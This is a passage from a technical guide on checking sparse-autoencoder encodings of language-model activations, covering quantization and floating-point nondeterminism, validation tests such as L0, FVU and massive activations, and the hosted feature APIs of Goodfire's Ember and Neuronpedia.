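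Latents with high peak values were the most likely to survive 6-bit rounding. In Gemma, 92% of the top quarter survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. Duan also pruned both models, setting their smallest weights to zero until perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit versions. Pruning and rounding mostly lost the same latents. The overlap between the two sets of lost latents (shared latents divided by latents in either set) was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma. According to Duan, an earlier pruning study, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), found that a latent's survival doesn't necessarily predict how much it matters to the model's output.

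These survival rates don't carry over directly to a commercial provider. Both models are small, and Duan simulated plain rounding rather than the more careful methods that many providers use. The study also counted only latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which excludes more than half of the Gemma dictionary, including any latents for rare topics. Duan did not test whether the changes affect steering or other interventions.

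The size of the effect also depends heavily on the layer. Duan presents a second layer of Pythia as evidence that the result is not specific to one site. Survival declined at both layers, but 99.95% of latents survived 6-bit rounding at the second layer, compared with 62.4% at layer 4.

The Gemma baseline also looks oddly high. Before any rounding, its perplexity was 458.5 in the main test and 46.4 with longer context, while the loss of 2.94 on Neuronpedia's page for the same model corresponds to a perplexity of about 19, on different text. Duan attributes the 458.5 to restarting the context every 256 tokens, but that seems too small a handicap to explain it. Gemma models predict badly without a BOS token, and blocks cut from running text may lack one. If they did here, the activations in the study would be unusual too. The finding that perplexity can miss damage to latents probably stands,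 but the percentages need to be measured again.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, though it was about pruning and only in averages. They removed half the attention and MLP weights of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B using WANDA, which ranks each weight by its size times the norm of the input it multiplies. They then compared the original dictionaries with new ones trained on the pruned models.

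At layer 12 of Gemma, the original residual-stream dictionary explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, and the new one explained 88.3%. The original did better on loss, raising it by 0.109 instead of 0.172. The gap in explained variance was larger for attention outputs (80.2% against 85.9%) and MLP outputs (63.1% against 75.0%). However, the original dictionary's MLP test started from a model loss of 5.056, while the others started from 3.125, so the two MLP figures may not be comparable. Unlike the original Gemma Scope dictionaries, the new ones were trained on the Pile, so the comparison also involves a change of training text.

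Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining may be unnecessary. That seems fair for reconstruction, but they didn't check whether the same latents were active before and after pruning, and they left quantization to future work.

A provider's statement that it uses "4-bit weights" doesn't identify exactly which model the user is getting. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested how well 27 quantized builds could use and define rare words. The builds were in GGUF, a common file format for running models on personal computers. One common 4-bit variant, Q4_K_M, which gives more sensitive weights more bits, caused no clear loss in models of a billion parameters or more. Another 4-bit variant made some models lose several percent of their definitions. Builds of the same model from two suppliers also gave different results.

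Singh and colleagues tested vocabulary, not latents, so their result doesn't contradict Duan's. Latents may do better under Q4_K_M than under plain 4-bit rounding, but the user needs the exact build either way. Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally, downloads a Q4_K_M build by default for several models, so a researcher can end up using one unintentionally. Published interpretability work also uses compressed models, including the Secret Agenda study, which ran a 4-bit Llama. Detecting undisclosed reductions in a provider's precision is a separate problem from matching the settings it has disclosed.

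### Why the same request returns different activations

Even with fixed weights and formats, two identical requests can return different numbers, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next value above 1 is about 1.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 is added to either small number first, the result rounds to 1, and adding the other small number still gives 1.

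A model computes sums of thousands of products, and graphics processors (GPUs) split each sum into groups that they work on in parallel. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the grouping varies. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times gives exactly the same result, so the hardware isn't random. But the GPU routines, called kernels, may split sums differently for different batch sizes, and a server batches together requests that arrive at about the same time. A user's activations therefore depend on how busy the server is.

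The type of GPU also matters. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), different GPU generations may use different kernels and round differently inside their matrix units.

Khatri measured these effects for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B by running the same prompts in batches of 4, 8 and 16. The figures below are median differences at the last prompt token, divided by the activation's norm.

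| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.0049 |
| float16 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | unusable |
| float32 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000005 |

For Gemma, changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved the activations slightly more than switching from float32 to bfloat16 did (0.0049 versus 0.0044). The errors grew little with depth. They had no consistent direction, so averaging over repeated runs should reduce them.

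Khatri tested probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect one property from an activation, and not SAEs. Only 0.076% of the probes' classifications of prompts changed between configurations. An SAE has far more chances to flip, since each latent has its own boundary between active and inactive. If each of 16,384 latents flipped on one token in 10,000, an average of about 1.6 latents would flip per token.

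Generated text is much less stable than a fixed prompt. In bfloat16, changing the batch size made two runs diverge by the twentieth generated token in 25% of Khatri's cases, even though the model always chose the most likely token. In float32, it never did. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared bfloat16 with float16 on the same hardware and got different text for 49–100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. In one set of 59 prompts that gave different text, 30 had an exact tie between the top two tokens in bfloat16.

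Once the two runs produce different text, differences between their latents no longer measure rounding. Anyone comparing precision settings should therefore save the token IDs of one response and run them through both setups.

### Settings and a tolerance

The safest choice at most of the four places is the higher precision, but the costs differ.

| Place | Recommended setting | What to request or check |
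|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The released weights, without quantization | Exact revision or build; if quantized, the method and number of bits |
| Arithmetic | float32 if affordable, otherwise bfloat16 | GPU type, and whether the kernels give the same result at every batch size |
| Sent activations | float32, or bfloat16 if the model computed in it | Infinities, NaN and zero bits at the end of each number |
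| SAE | float32 for parameters, sums and thresholds | Automatic conversion to 16 bits switched off; fixed θ for BatchTopK |

Running the SAE in float32 takes little extra compute, because it is far smaller than the model. Switching off TF32 on recent Nvidia GPUs also preserves precision, because this mode speeds up float32 multiplication by using only 10 mantissa bits. Thinking Machines describes kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, which makes bfloat16 runs repeatable on one type of GPU but no more accurate.

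A user comparing two runs should compare their activations first. On identical prompts in bfloat16, a median relative difference of up to about 0.02 is plausible, which is slightly above the largest median Khatri measured. In float32, it should be closer to one part in a million. A difference above 0.1 at an early layer usually means the two runs processed different tokens, and Khatri used that cut-off to detect such mismatches.

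For latents, it's better to compare pre-activations than final values, because a move from 35.1 to 34.95 is tiny before the threshold and looks enormous after it. As a starting point for bfloat16, the user can allow a difference of

t = 0.001 × ‖w‖ × ‖x‖

which is about five to ten times what Khatri's median errors would produce in a random direction. With an activation of norm 200 and an encoder row of length one, t is 0.2. The latent that moved from 35.1 to 34.95 has then flipped within the tolerance, while one that moved from 38 to 34 has not. With TopK, the K-th largest value can move as well, so a latent that drops out should have been within about 2t of it.

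A measured tolerance is better than this rule of thumb. The user can send the same few thousand tokens at several times of day, so that the server's load varies, and record how far each latent's pre-activation moves. The 99.9th percentile of those differences can replace t. If a latent's pre-activation on a token is within that distance of its threshold, this variation could change whether the latent is active, so no finding should depend on it. If many latents move further than this, rounding is an unlikely cause, and the user should first compare the token IDs and then ask whether the provider has changed the weights.

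## Testing the encoding before reading any latent

An encoding that uses the wrong layer, scale, tokens or precision can still produce a plausible list of latents. Six tests catch most of these mistakes. They work best in order, because each is easier to interpret once the earlier ones have passed. The first two need only a few prompts, and the later ones need up to about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text.

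### Shapes, norms and a reference output

There should be one activation vector per token ID, every vector should have the length the encoder expects, and no entry should be infinite or NaN. The user then computes the norm of each vector. For the layer-12 Gemma Scope dictionary, Neuronpedia lists an average input norm of 149. If ordinary tokens all have a norm of 1 or 48, someone has normalized the activations. A norm near 149 rules out this normalization, but the activations could still come from a neighbouring layer with a similar norm.

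The same page has figures for checking the decoder. The reconstructions have an average norm of 138 and an average cosine similarity to the activations of 0.92. From these, the squared error should be about

149² + 138² − 2 × 149 × 138 × 0.92 ≈ 3,400

The mean squared error on the page is 1.54 per coordinate, or about 3,500 summed over 2,304 coordinates, so the figures are consistent. A user can expect similar values on similar text. A reconstruction whose norm is several times the activation's usually indicates a scaling mistake.

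The second test uses the provider's reference text, if there is one. The user compares token IDs first, then activations, pre-activations, latent values and the reconstruction, within the tolerance for the precision in use. The first mismatch narrows down the cause. If the activations match but the pre-activations don't, the fault is in the user's encoder, for example in the decoder bias or the normalization constant. If the activations differ, the cause is the tokens, the site, the precision or the model's weights.

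Without a reference, the user can still test the encoder by passing the same vectors through the trainer's loading code and comparing the outputs. This does not test whether the activations are correct.

### Average L0

The third test compares the average L0 with the published figure. Goodfire gives 91 for its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, trained on layer 19, and 121 for its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary. The announcement doesn't report FVU or delta loss, so L0 is the only number in it that a user can try to match.

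The measured L0 is unlikely to match the published figure exactly, even when everything is correct. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran 24 Gemma Scope dictionaries on Wikipedia text. L0 ranged from 2.5% below to 18% above the figure in each dictionary's name. The same margins would give about 89–107 for Goodfire's smaller dictionary and 118–143 for the larger one. Goodfire doesn't say what text it used to measure L0, so a slightly wider range is reasonable.

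In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi reported a failed check on a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 20 of the base Gemma 2 9B, which had been applied to the chat model. The dictionary's published L0 was 68. The first of 83 tokens had 5,245 active latents. The other 82 had between 56 and 155, with an average of 105. Including the first token raises the average to 167.

The first token is almost certainly BOS, which the user should have masked. The remaining excess, 105 active latents instead of 68, has a different cause. Google replied in the thread that chat models generally have larger activation norms, so more latents fire. A base dictionary for Mistral 7B showed a smaller rise, from 95 active latents on the base model to 126 on the chat model. Google's explanation is plausible, but one short prompt can't rule out a small scaling error as well. Running the base model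 on the same text would settle it, because L0 should fall to about 68 if the scaling is correct.

### FVU and massive activations

FVU tests the site and the scale together, and unlike L0 it works for TopK dictionaries. A common mistake is to divide the error by the squared norm of the activations instead of their variance around the mean. With Neuronpedia's figures, this gives about 0.16 instead of 0.25. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) uses the uncentred version and calls the result explained variance, so its values aren't comparable with an ordinary FVU.

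Massive activations cause a larger distortion. A few tokens, usually including the first, have activations with norms ten to a hundred times those of other tokens. A token with 50 times the usual norm can count 2,500 times as much in the FVU. These activations also point in nearly the same direction, so that direction accounts for most of the variance and is the first principal component (PC1).

Delisle and Tan studied the effect in ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They took residual-stream activations from the middle block of each model on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. They trained TopK dictionaries on these activations, with K = 64 and four times as many latents as the activation has entries, and repeated the training from different random starting points, usually five. They measured FVU on new text, both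 in total and for the part of each activation outside PC1.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total variance explained | Variance outside PC1 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.74% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.50% | 98.72% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.58% | 95.33% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.29% | 93.33% | 21.7% |

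The Qwen dictionary looks nearly perfect but misses a third of everything outside one direction. If w is PC1's share of the variance, the total is a weighted average:

FVU_total = w × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) × FVU_outside

When PC1 holds 99.9% of the variance, missing 33% of the remaining 0.1% lowers the total variance explained by only 0.033 percentage points. With Qwen's more exact share of 99.888%, the drop is 0.037 points, which gives the 99.96% in the table. The dictionaries reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so FVU_total / (1 − w) is a good estimate of the FVU outside PC1.

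These dictionaries were trained and tested with the first token included, which many public releases exclude. Leaving out the first position reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. Masking BOS is not enough for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the share stays at 99.7% because massive activations also occur later in the text.

Tokens with extreme activation norms can badly mislead someone testing a downloaded Qwen-Scope dictionary. Qwen-Scope's trainers removed such activations but didn't specify the cut-off. On all tokens, Delisle and Tan measured an FVU of 1.02 for the K = 50 dictionary at layer 7 of Qwen3 8B, which is worse than always predicting the mean. The FVU fell to 0.24 when they removed the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms. At layer 30, removing the outliers raised the FVU from 0.07 to 0.28. A user who tested on all tokens would reject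 a working dictionary at layer 7 and greatly overrate the one at layer 30.

Cagnetta and Acevedo discard BOS and then every token whose squared norm is more than 20 times the median, or whose norm is more than about 4.5 times the median. Without this rule, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error at layers 6–15 of Qwen3 8B. The exact threshold can matter, although they report that it doesn't. In the Qwen-Scope test, a cut-off of 20 times the median norm removed nothing at layer 30, while 5 and 10 times both worked. About five times the median norm is a sensible default once the distribution of norms has been checked.

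Removing outlier tokens may still leave one dominant direction. For the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries that Delisle and Tan tested, FVU outside PC1 was typically 2.1 times the total, even though they had excluded start, end and padding tokens. The user should therefore calculate FVU three times:

1. on all tokens except those the trainer excluded
2. on the same tokens without the norm outliers, with the mean recomputed
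3. on the tokens from step 2, with PC1 removed from both the activations and the errors

For the third value, let c be the activation minus the mean, e the reconstruction error and v a vector of length one along PC1, estimated from the remaining tokens:

FVU_outside = sum of ‖e − (v·e)v‖² / sum of ‖c − (v·c)v‖²

The first value is usually the one to compare with a published figure, unless the publisher also filtered by norm. The third better measures how much of the remaining information the dictionary captures. If PC1 holds only a few percent of the variance after step 2, the last two values will be close.

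### Latent frequencies and known triggers

The fifth test counts how often each latent is active. The average frequency is L0 divided by the number of latents, or about 0.18% for Goodfire's larger dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues measured frequencies over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that most latents are rarely active, but a small cluster is active extremely often. A few latents that fire on most tokens are therefore normal, but hundreds are not.

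Silent latents are harder to interpret. A latent that fires on average once in 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of that size. Training can also leave a dictionary with dead latents, which never fire on any text. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace many of these to the mean activation. Their argument splits a pre-activation into two parts, written here with the encoder bias included. If w is a latent's encoder row, b its bias and μ the mean activation, then

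w·x + b = (w·μ + b) + w·(x − μ)

Only the second part depends on the text. When the mean is large compared with the variation around it, the first part determines whether most latents always fire or never fire. In the protein model ESM3, this left 83% of latents dead at the start of training, and subtracting the mean reduced the share to almost zero.

The same equation explains a common fault in a finished dictionary. Training adjusts b to the mean μ of the training activations. If the user's activations have a different mean μ′, every latent's pre-activation shifts by w·(μ′ − μ) on every token. Skipping the decoder-bias subtraction causes a similar shift.

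The last test uses a few latents with obvious triggers, such as text in French, a closing bracket in code or the name of a particular city. The user writes about ten sentences with the trigger and ten without, then checks that the latent fires on the right tokens and stays off elsewhere. Simple triggers are best because the aim is to test the encoding, not the label.

This test can catch the use of the wrong dictionary file, which the other tests miss. Lieberum and colleagues released several dictionaries with different L0 values for each layer and site, more than 2,000 in all. Latent 5,000 in one is unrelated to latent 5,000 in another, even when both have the same width. Someone who loads the wrong file and compares its L0 with the figure in that file's name will pass every numerical test but read labels from a different dictionary.

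### From symptom to cause

A JumpReLU latent is active when w·x + b exceeds its threshold θ. Most faults change one of these terms, so the symptoms suggest which one to check.

| Symptom | What happens in the encoder | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Far too many active latents | w·x swamps b and θ, or θ is missing | Raw activations with parameters meant for scaled ones; ReLU instead of JumpReLU; wrong site |
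| Almost no active latents | w·x is too small to reach θ | Scaled activations with folded parameters; a site with much smaller norms |
| The same latents on every token | The sum barely depends on x, or has a constant offset | Activations scaled down too far; decoder bias subtracted twice or not at all; centred activations |
| Good results except at position 0 | One x has a huge norm | Unmasked BOS or another first token with a massive activation |
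| Thousands of latents at a few later tokens | The same, further along | Massive activations elsewhere; padding; a second BOS |
| Errors grow with distance from one layer | x moves gradually away from the training activations | That layer is probably the right site; if the user chose another, the numbering is off |
| L0 too high by about half | w·x is slightly too large for many latents | Base dictionary on a chat model; a poorly estimated constant |
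| Correct L0 but high FVU | TopK fixes L0 whatever x is | TopK dictionary with the wrong site or scale |
| FVU above 1 | The reconstruction is worse than the mean | Reconstruction left in scaled units; massive activations |
| Good L0 and FVU, but known latents don't respond | The encoding works, but the numbering or alignment is wrong | Another dictionary of the same width; latents paired with the wrong tokens |

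When the same latents fire everywhere, encoding a vector of zeros helps to identify the cause, because the result depends only on b. If the zero vector gives nearly the same latents and values as real text, the activations are too small to affect the encoding much, as in the three-latent example of scaled activations with folded parameters. If the zero vector gives different latents, a constant offset is more likely. For the layer symptom, the user can reuse the search over candidate sites.

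### What read-only access cannot test

None of these tests shows whether the model could use the reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues note that FVU ignores how errors affect the model's output. They found roughly comparable FVU across sites, but consistently higher delta loss for the residual stream than for attention or MLP outputs.

A user with read-only access has to ask the provider to run the delta loss test. The request should specify the text, the site and which tokens to replace. The provider should also insert the original activations as a control, which should leave the loss the same. Tokens excluded from training should keep their real activations, because the model depends heavily on some of them. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 part of every activation in Qwen 2.5 7B with its average, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44.

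With an open-weight model, the user can also run the remaining layers locally, once from the real activations and once from the reconstructions. This requires the activations of every token in the text. For a dictionary at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, the 29 remaining layers and the output matrix take up about 52 GB at two bytes per parameter. If memory is short, the user can load the layers one at a time.

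Otherwise the user has to rely on published values, such as Neuronpedia's delta loss of 0.11 for the Gemma Scope dictionary. These values hold for correctly encoded activations, so they apply only if the user's L0 and FVU match the figures published with them.

With read-only access, a user also can't tell which latents matter most to the model. Researchers usually measure this by ablation, setting one latent to zero in the reconstruction and recording the rise in loss. The resulting ranking can be unreliable even when the provider does the ablations. Delisle and Tan ranked latents this way and looked for each one in a second training run, counting a match if the two decoder columns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. In the five most affected models, between 43.5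 and 48 of the top 50 had no match.

The explanation is again PC1. Suppose an activation is (100, 0), with PC1 along the first axis. One latent with column (1, 0) and value 100 reconstructs it exactly. So do two latents with columns (0.5, 0.866) and (0.5, −0.866), each with value 100, because their second components cancel. TopK doesn't penalise large values, so training doesn't favour the first solution, and in many dimensions there are countless versions of the second. Removing one of the pair leaves (50, 86.6) or (50, −86.6), with a large error along the second axis, where the original activation was zero. Each latent therefore looks very important, although another training run would use a different pair.

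Delisle and Tan tested this account by adding a small penalty on latent values when training on GPT-2. The share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the FVU outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. Ordinary ReLU dictionaries, which are trained with such a penalty, didn't show the problem in any model tested. The two Gemma models didn't show it even with TopK, and 87% and 92% of their top latents had matches.

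The proposed correction, PC1 bypass, subtracts the mean and the PC1 part of each activation before training. The dictionary learns to reconstruct the rest, and the user adds both back afterwards. In the affected models with a full ranking, the share of top latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The Qwen 2.5 7B dictionary's error outside PC1 also fell from 33% to 22%, and its delta loss fell by 44%. These gains were much smaller in the other models, where error outside PC1 fell by at most 5%.

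For a finished dictionary, the weights stay unchanged, and the ranking omits every latent whose decoder column has a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with the first principal component (PC1) of the activations. This excludes 0.7–3.9% of the working latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 have matches. A user can flag the excluded latents with only the decoder and a sample of activations. The sample must include the tokens with massive activations, because they define PC1.

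The result may be less severe for public dictionaries. In GPT-2, leaving the first position out of the importance ranking raised the share of top-ranked latents with a match in another run from 5.5% to 70%, without any retraining. Many releases never train on that position, and Delisle and Tan measured only reconstruction for the public dictionaries, not agreement between runs. Bypass makes little difference across the whole dictionary, where only 44–68% of latents have a match with or without it.

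## Using a hosted feature API: Goodfire's Ember and Neuronpedia

With a hosted feature API, the provider chooses the site, scaling, tokens and precision, and the caller can't inspect those choices. A call to Goodfire's Ember specified only the model, the messages and, optionally, particular latents. It had no setting for the layer, the normalization constant, the number format or the BOS token. A provider can also change the dictionary or the software behind a model name without the caller noticing.

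### An Ember session

Goodfire offered Ember through a Python package that calls latents "features". According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a caller needed only an API key and the name of a model to start. Callers usually began by searching for latents. In Goodfire's *Accessing Features*, the query "formal writing style" returned the ten latents whose labels were closest to it in meaning. A search like this compares the query with the labels and doesn't run the language model, so it misses any latent with a poor label.

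The `inspect` function then ran the model on a conversation and ranked the active latents. By default it ranked them by the number of tokens on which they were active, although the quickstart describes a ranking by activation strength. A latent that was weakly active on 30 tokens therefore ranked above one that was very strongly active only on the punchline of a joke. To find latents like the second, the caller had to set the ranking to "max" or look at single tokens.

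The `activations` function returned a matrix with one row per token and one column per latent. Goodfire describes each entry as the latent's activation strength but gives no unit, so users had to check whether the scales matched before comparing these values with a local encoding. The `contrast` function took two sets of conversations and returned the latents that best distinguished them.

Ember could also steer the model by changing a latent's value during generation, which a user who only receives activations cannot do. In Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, the model described the Andromeda Galaxy while a latent for pirate speech was turned up. At a strength of 0.4 a few pirate phrases appeared, and at about 0.5 the whole style changed. At 1 many of the facts were wrong, and at 1.4 all of them were. Claude, which rated the answers for coherence and pirate style, still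 gave a high score at 1.4.

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains the calculation for an earlier model. If ε is the reconstruction error x − x̂ and f̃ is the edited list of latent values, the service continues the run from

x̃ = W_dec f̃ + b_dec + ε

Adding the reconstruction error ε back preserves everything the SAE failed to capture. If Ember kept this method, it computed ε whenever it steered, but `activations` didn't return it.

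### The three-latent classifier

Latent values can also serve as inputs to a classifier. In the launch post, Goodfire describes a decision tree that classified the sentiment of financial news with 75% accuracy. The tree was a short series of yes-or-no questions about the values of three latents from Llama 3.1 8B, labeled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion".

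The post leaves out the dataset, the number of test examples, the class balance and how Goodfire chose the three latents. Without the class balance, it is hard to say whether 75% is good. If three quarters of the test sentences were positive, a classifier that always predicted "positive" would also score 75%.

The post refers readers to a notebook for details. Goodfire's *Decision Trees with Features* is a version of that notebook for the older Llama 3 8B. It yields three different latents, so it doesn't document the 75% result, but it probably shows the method.

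The notebook takes financial sentences marked positive, negative or neutral and uses only the positive and negative ones, which makes the task easier. It runs `contrast` on 100 sentences of each kind, with the correct answer ("good" or "bad") attached, and gets 85 candidate latents. It then collects the latents' values on 150 positive and 150 negative sentences without the answers, using half for training and half for testing. The code trains a decision tree on every possible set of one, two or three latents and keeps the tree with the best F1 for each set size. F1 combines the share of positive sentences found with the share of "positive" predictions that are correct.

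The notebook prints F1 and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes). Together, these determine how many of the 150 test sentences each winning tree classified correctly.

| Latents in the tree | Trees compared | F1 | Positive sentences correct | Negative sentences correct | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 0.686 | 71 of 72 | 14 of 78 | 56.7% |
| 2 | 3,570 | 0.717 | 57 of 72 | 48 of 78 | 70.0% |
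| 3 | 98,770 | 0.727 | 64 of 72 | 38 of 78 | 68.0% |

The three-latent tree has the best F1, but it classifies fewer than half of the negative sentences correctly, and its accuracy is lower than the two-latent tree's. F1 is a lenient metric here, since labeling every sentence positive would score 0.649.

Even 68% is too high, because the notebook chooses the best tree on the same sentences it uses to report the score. If 98,770 trees guessed at random and independently, the best of them would get about 68% of 150 sentences right by luck. There is likely some real signal, because the real trees share latents, which probably reduces the contribution of luck, and because the two-latent tree reached 70% in a much smaller search. But the 100 sentences of each class used in `contrast` are also among the 150 used for the trees, so most of the test sentences had already helped to choose the candidates.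 A fair test would score one finished tree on new sentences. Goodfire may have done this for the 75%, but the launch post doesn't describe it.

### From launch to deprecation

Goodfire launched Ember on 23 December 2024 with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. On 10 January 2025, it released the weights of the service's dictionaries. In a note added to the launch post in April 2025, Goodfire describes Ember as a general-purpose interpretability platform for many kinds of models and the Llama service as an early application of it.

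According to a February 2026 notice on two of Goodfire's older research posts, its "SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated". The notice includes no reason or shutdown date, but deprecation normally means that a developer advises against using a product and may switch it off. In its funding announcement that month, Goodfire described a "model design environment" that it uses for its own research and deploys with customers.

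The product on Goodfire's website is now Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes it as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an agent that plans and runs experiments. Companies can request access. Verdantix, a research firm, describes a downloadable macOS version for individual researchers and an enterprise version that runs on a team's own infrastructure. Silico is for people who have a model to examine, and neither description mentions a public API for the two Llama dictionaries.

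API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, a directory entry scored in October 2026, reports that the company is consolidating its Ember work into Silico. The entry still lists the Ember API, but API Evangelist compiles its entries from public documentation, so the listing is weak evidence that the API still works. The API is therefore a poor choice for new studies.

### Weights without their labels

The open weights are still available, but the service that held their official labels has shut down. Goodfire directs readers to the Ember package for labels on the 70B dictionary's model card, and the weights file contains no descriptions of the latents.

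In the package's source code, Goodfire defines each feature as a record with four entries: an identifier, a label, the highest value seen in the training data, and the latent's position in the SAE. While the service was running, the `lookup` function returned these records for any list of positions. Anyone who saved them can still use the positions to match Goodfire's labels to the file.

A published result is therefore reproducible if it gives the latent's position, but often isn't if it gives only the label. For example, the decision-tree notebook's printed output names latents such as "Currency symbols and abbreviations" without their positions, so a reader with the right weights file wouldn't know which encoder row to use. The notebook also relies on `contrast`, which ran on Goodfire's servers. This step included reranking the candidates by the queries "bull market" and "bear market".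 To repeat the experiment locally, a reader would have to write a substitute, such as one that ranks latents by the difference in their average values between the two sets, and it might select different candidates.

Users of any hosted service can avoid this by saving the latent's number, the exact name of the dictionary, the label with its source and date, and the returned values for a few short texts. They can later use those values to check that a local encoding produces the same result.

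### Neuronpedia's service for the same dictionary

Neuronpedia added Goodfire's 70B dictionary almost a year after Ember's launch. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* dates the announcement to 12 November 2025, and the release was still on the site a year later. *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, also from Neuronpedia, lists functions that return the values of one latent on a text, the strongest latents on the whole text, or the strongest latents at each token. Steering followed on 22 November.

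One request could contain up to four prompts of at most 256 tokens each. At 1,024 tokens per request, the 100,000 tokens needed for a thorough test would take 98 requests. The limit on prompt length is a more serious problem than the number of requests, because splitting a long conversation changes the activations.

These limits may have risen since. On 31 August 2026, Johnny Lin, Neuronpedia's main contributor, announced in *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) that Neuronpedia now runs on new software called interp-engine, which is fast enough to allow higher rate limits and longer texts. The software builds on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and can read or change activations at 34 standard hook points. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library on one large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

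Lin's team compared the software's output with that of other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in some of the other tools. This is reassuring, but it also shows that interpretability software can return wrong activations without anyone noticing. Results may differ slightly from those returned before the software changed, so it helps to record the date of each request. interp-engine is open source, so a user with enough hardware can run Llama 3.3 70B on it locally and get the activations that the hosted service doesn't return.

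Neuronpedia had other language models write new labels instead of using Ember's. It labels latent 34,792 "each one", which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote, and shows "No Scores" beside the label. In one snapshot, latent 44,478 had no label, though a visitor could ask Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to write one. A study that uses Ember's labels may therefore describe a latent in different words from one that uses Neuronpedia's. According to *API and Exports*, Neuronpedia offers bulk downloads for some dictionaries and usually prepares others within 48 hours of a request, so users can keep a copy of its labels.

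Neuronpedia also saves the activations from searches and steering so that it can show them again without using a GPU, according to its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). If a repeated search returns the saved result, the two answers will match exactly, even if the values vary between runs. Tests of a single latent are not saved, so they are better for measuring that variation. The terms also don't guarantee that results are correct.

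### The size of the reply and what it omits

For Llama 3.3 70B, returning latents instead of activations cuts the data per token to about a seventeenth. Each activation has 8,192 numbers, which take up 16,384 bytes at two bytes each. An average of 121 latents are active per token, and at four bytes for each one's index and four for its value, they take up 968 bytes.

| Data returned | Bytes per token | For 100,000 tokens |
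|---|---|---|
| Raw activation, 16-bit | 16,384 | 1.6 GB |
| 121 active latents | 968 | 97 MB |
| Ten strongest latents | 80 | 8 MB |
| Full matrix of 65,536 latents, 64-bit | 524,288 | 52 GB |

The last row shows that latents save space only if the software leaves out the zeros. Ember's `activations` function returned an ordinary array of 64-bit numbers. For a dictionary with 65,536 latents, that array takes 32 times as much memory as the raw activations, unless the caller asks for only a few latents or converts the array to a sparse format.

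The caller cannot compute the reconstruction error without the original activation x. A user who has the weights can multiply the returned latents by the decoder to obtain x̂, but cannot compare it with x. The error varies between texts. Goodfire trained its dictionary on chat conversations, so it may fit a casual question well and a legal contract badly, yet the two lists of latents would look equally complete.

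Several of the usual tests are therefore impossible, and a service that returns only the strongest latents rules out more of them.

| Check | Raw activations | All active latents | Strongest latents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation norms and candidate sites | Yes | No | No |
| FVU | Yes | No | No |
| Average L0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Latent frequencies | Yes | Yes | Only a lower bound |
| Latents with known triggers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if strong enough to be listed |
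| A second dictionary | Yes | No | No |

The per-token search on Neuronpedia's website also has a density threshold, set to 0.75%, which presumably hides latents that are active on more than that share of tokens. If so, counting the latents in the results would underestimate L0.

Users may be able to partly work around the missing activations. Neuronpedia's documentation for its inference server's client lists 12 operations, none of which returns a whole activation or a reconstruction error. But one of them accepts a vector and a hook point and returns that vector's values on a text. If these values are dot products with the activation, a user could submit a latent's encoder row, add the bias from the weights file to the returned value, and compare the result with the value the service reports for that latent. A mismatch would suggest that the service scales the activations or handles the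 biases differently. Recovering a complete activation this way would take 8,192 vectors per text, so the method is practical only for spot checks, and only if the public API offers the operation for this model.

### When to use which

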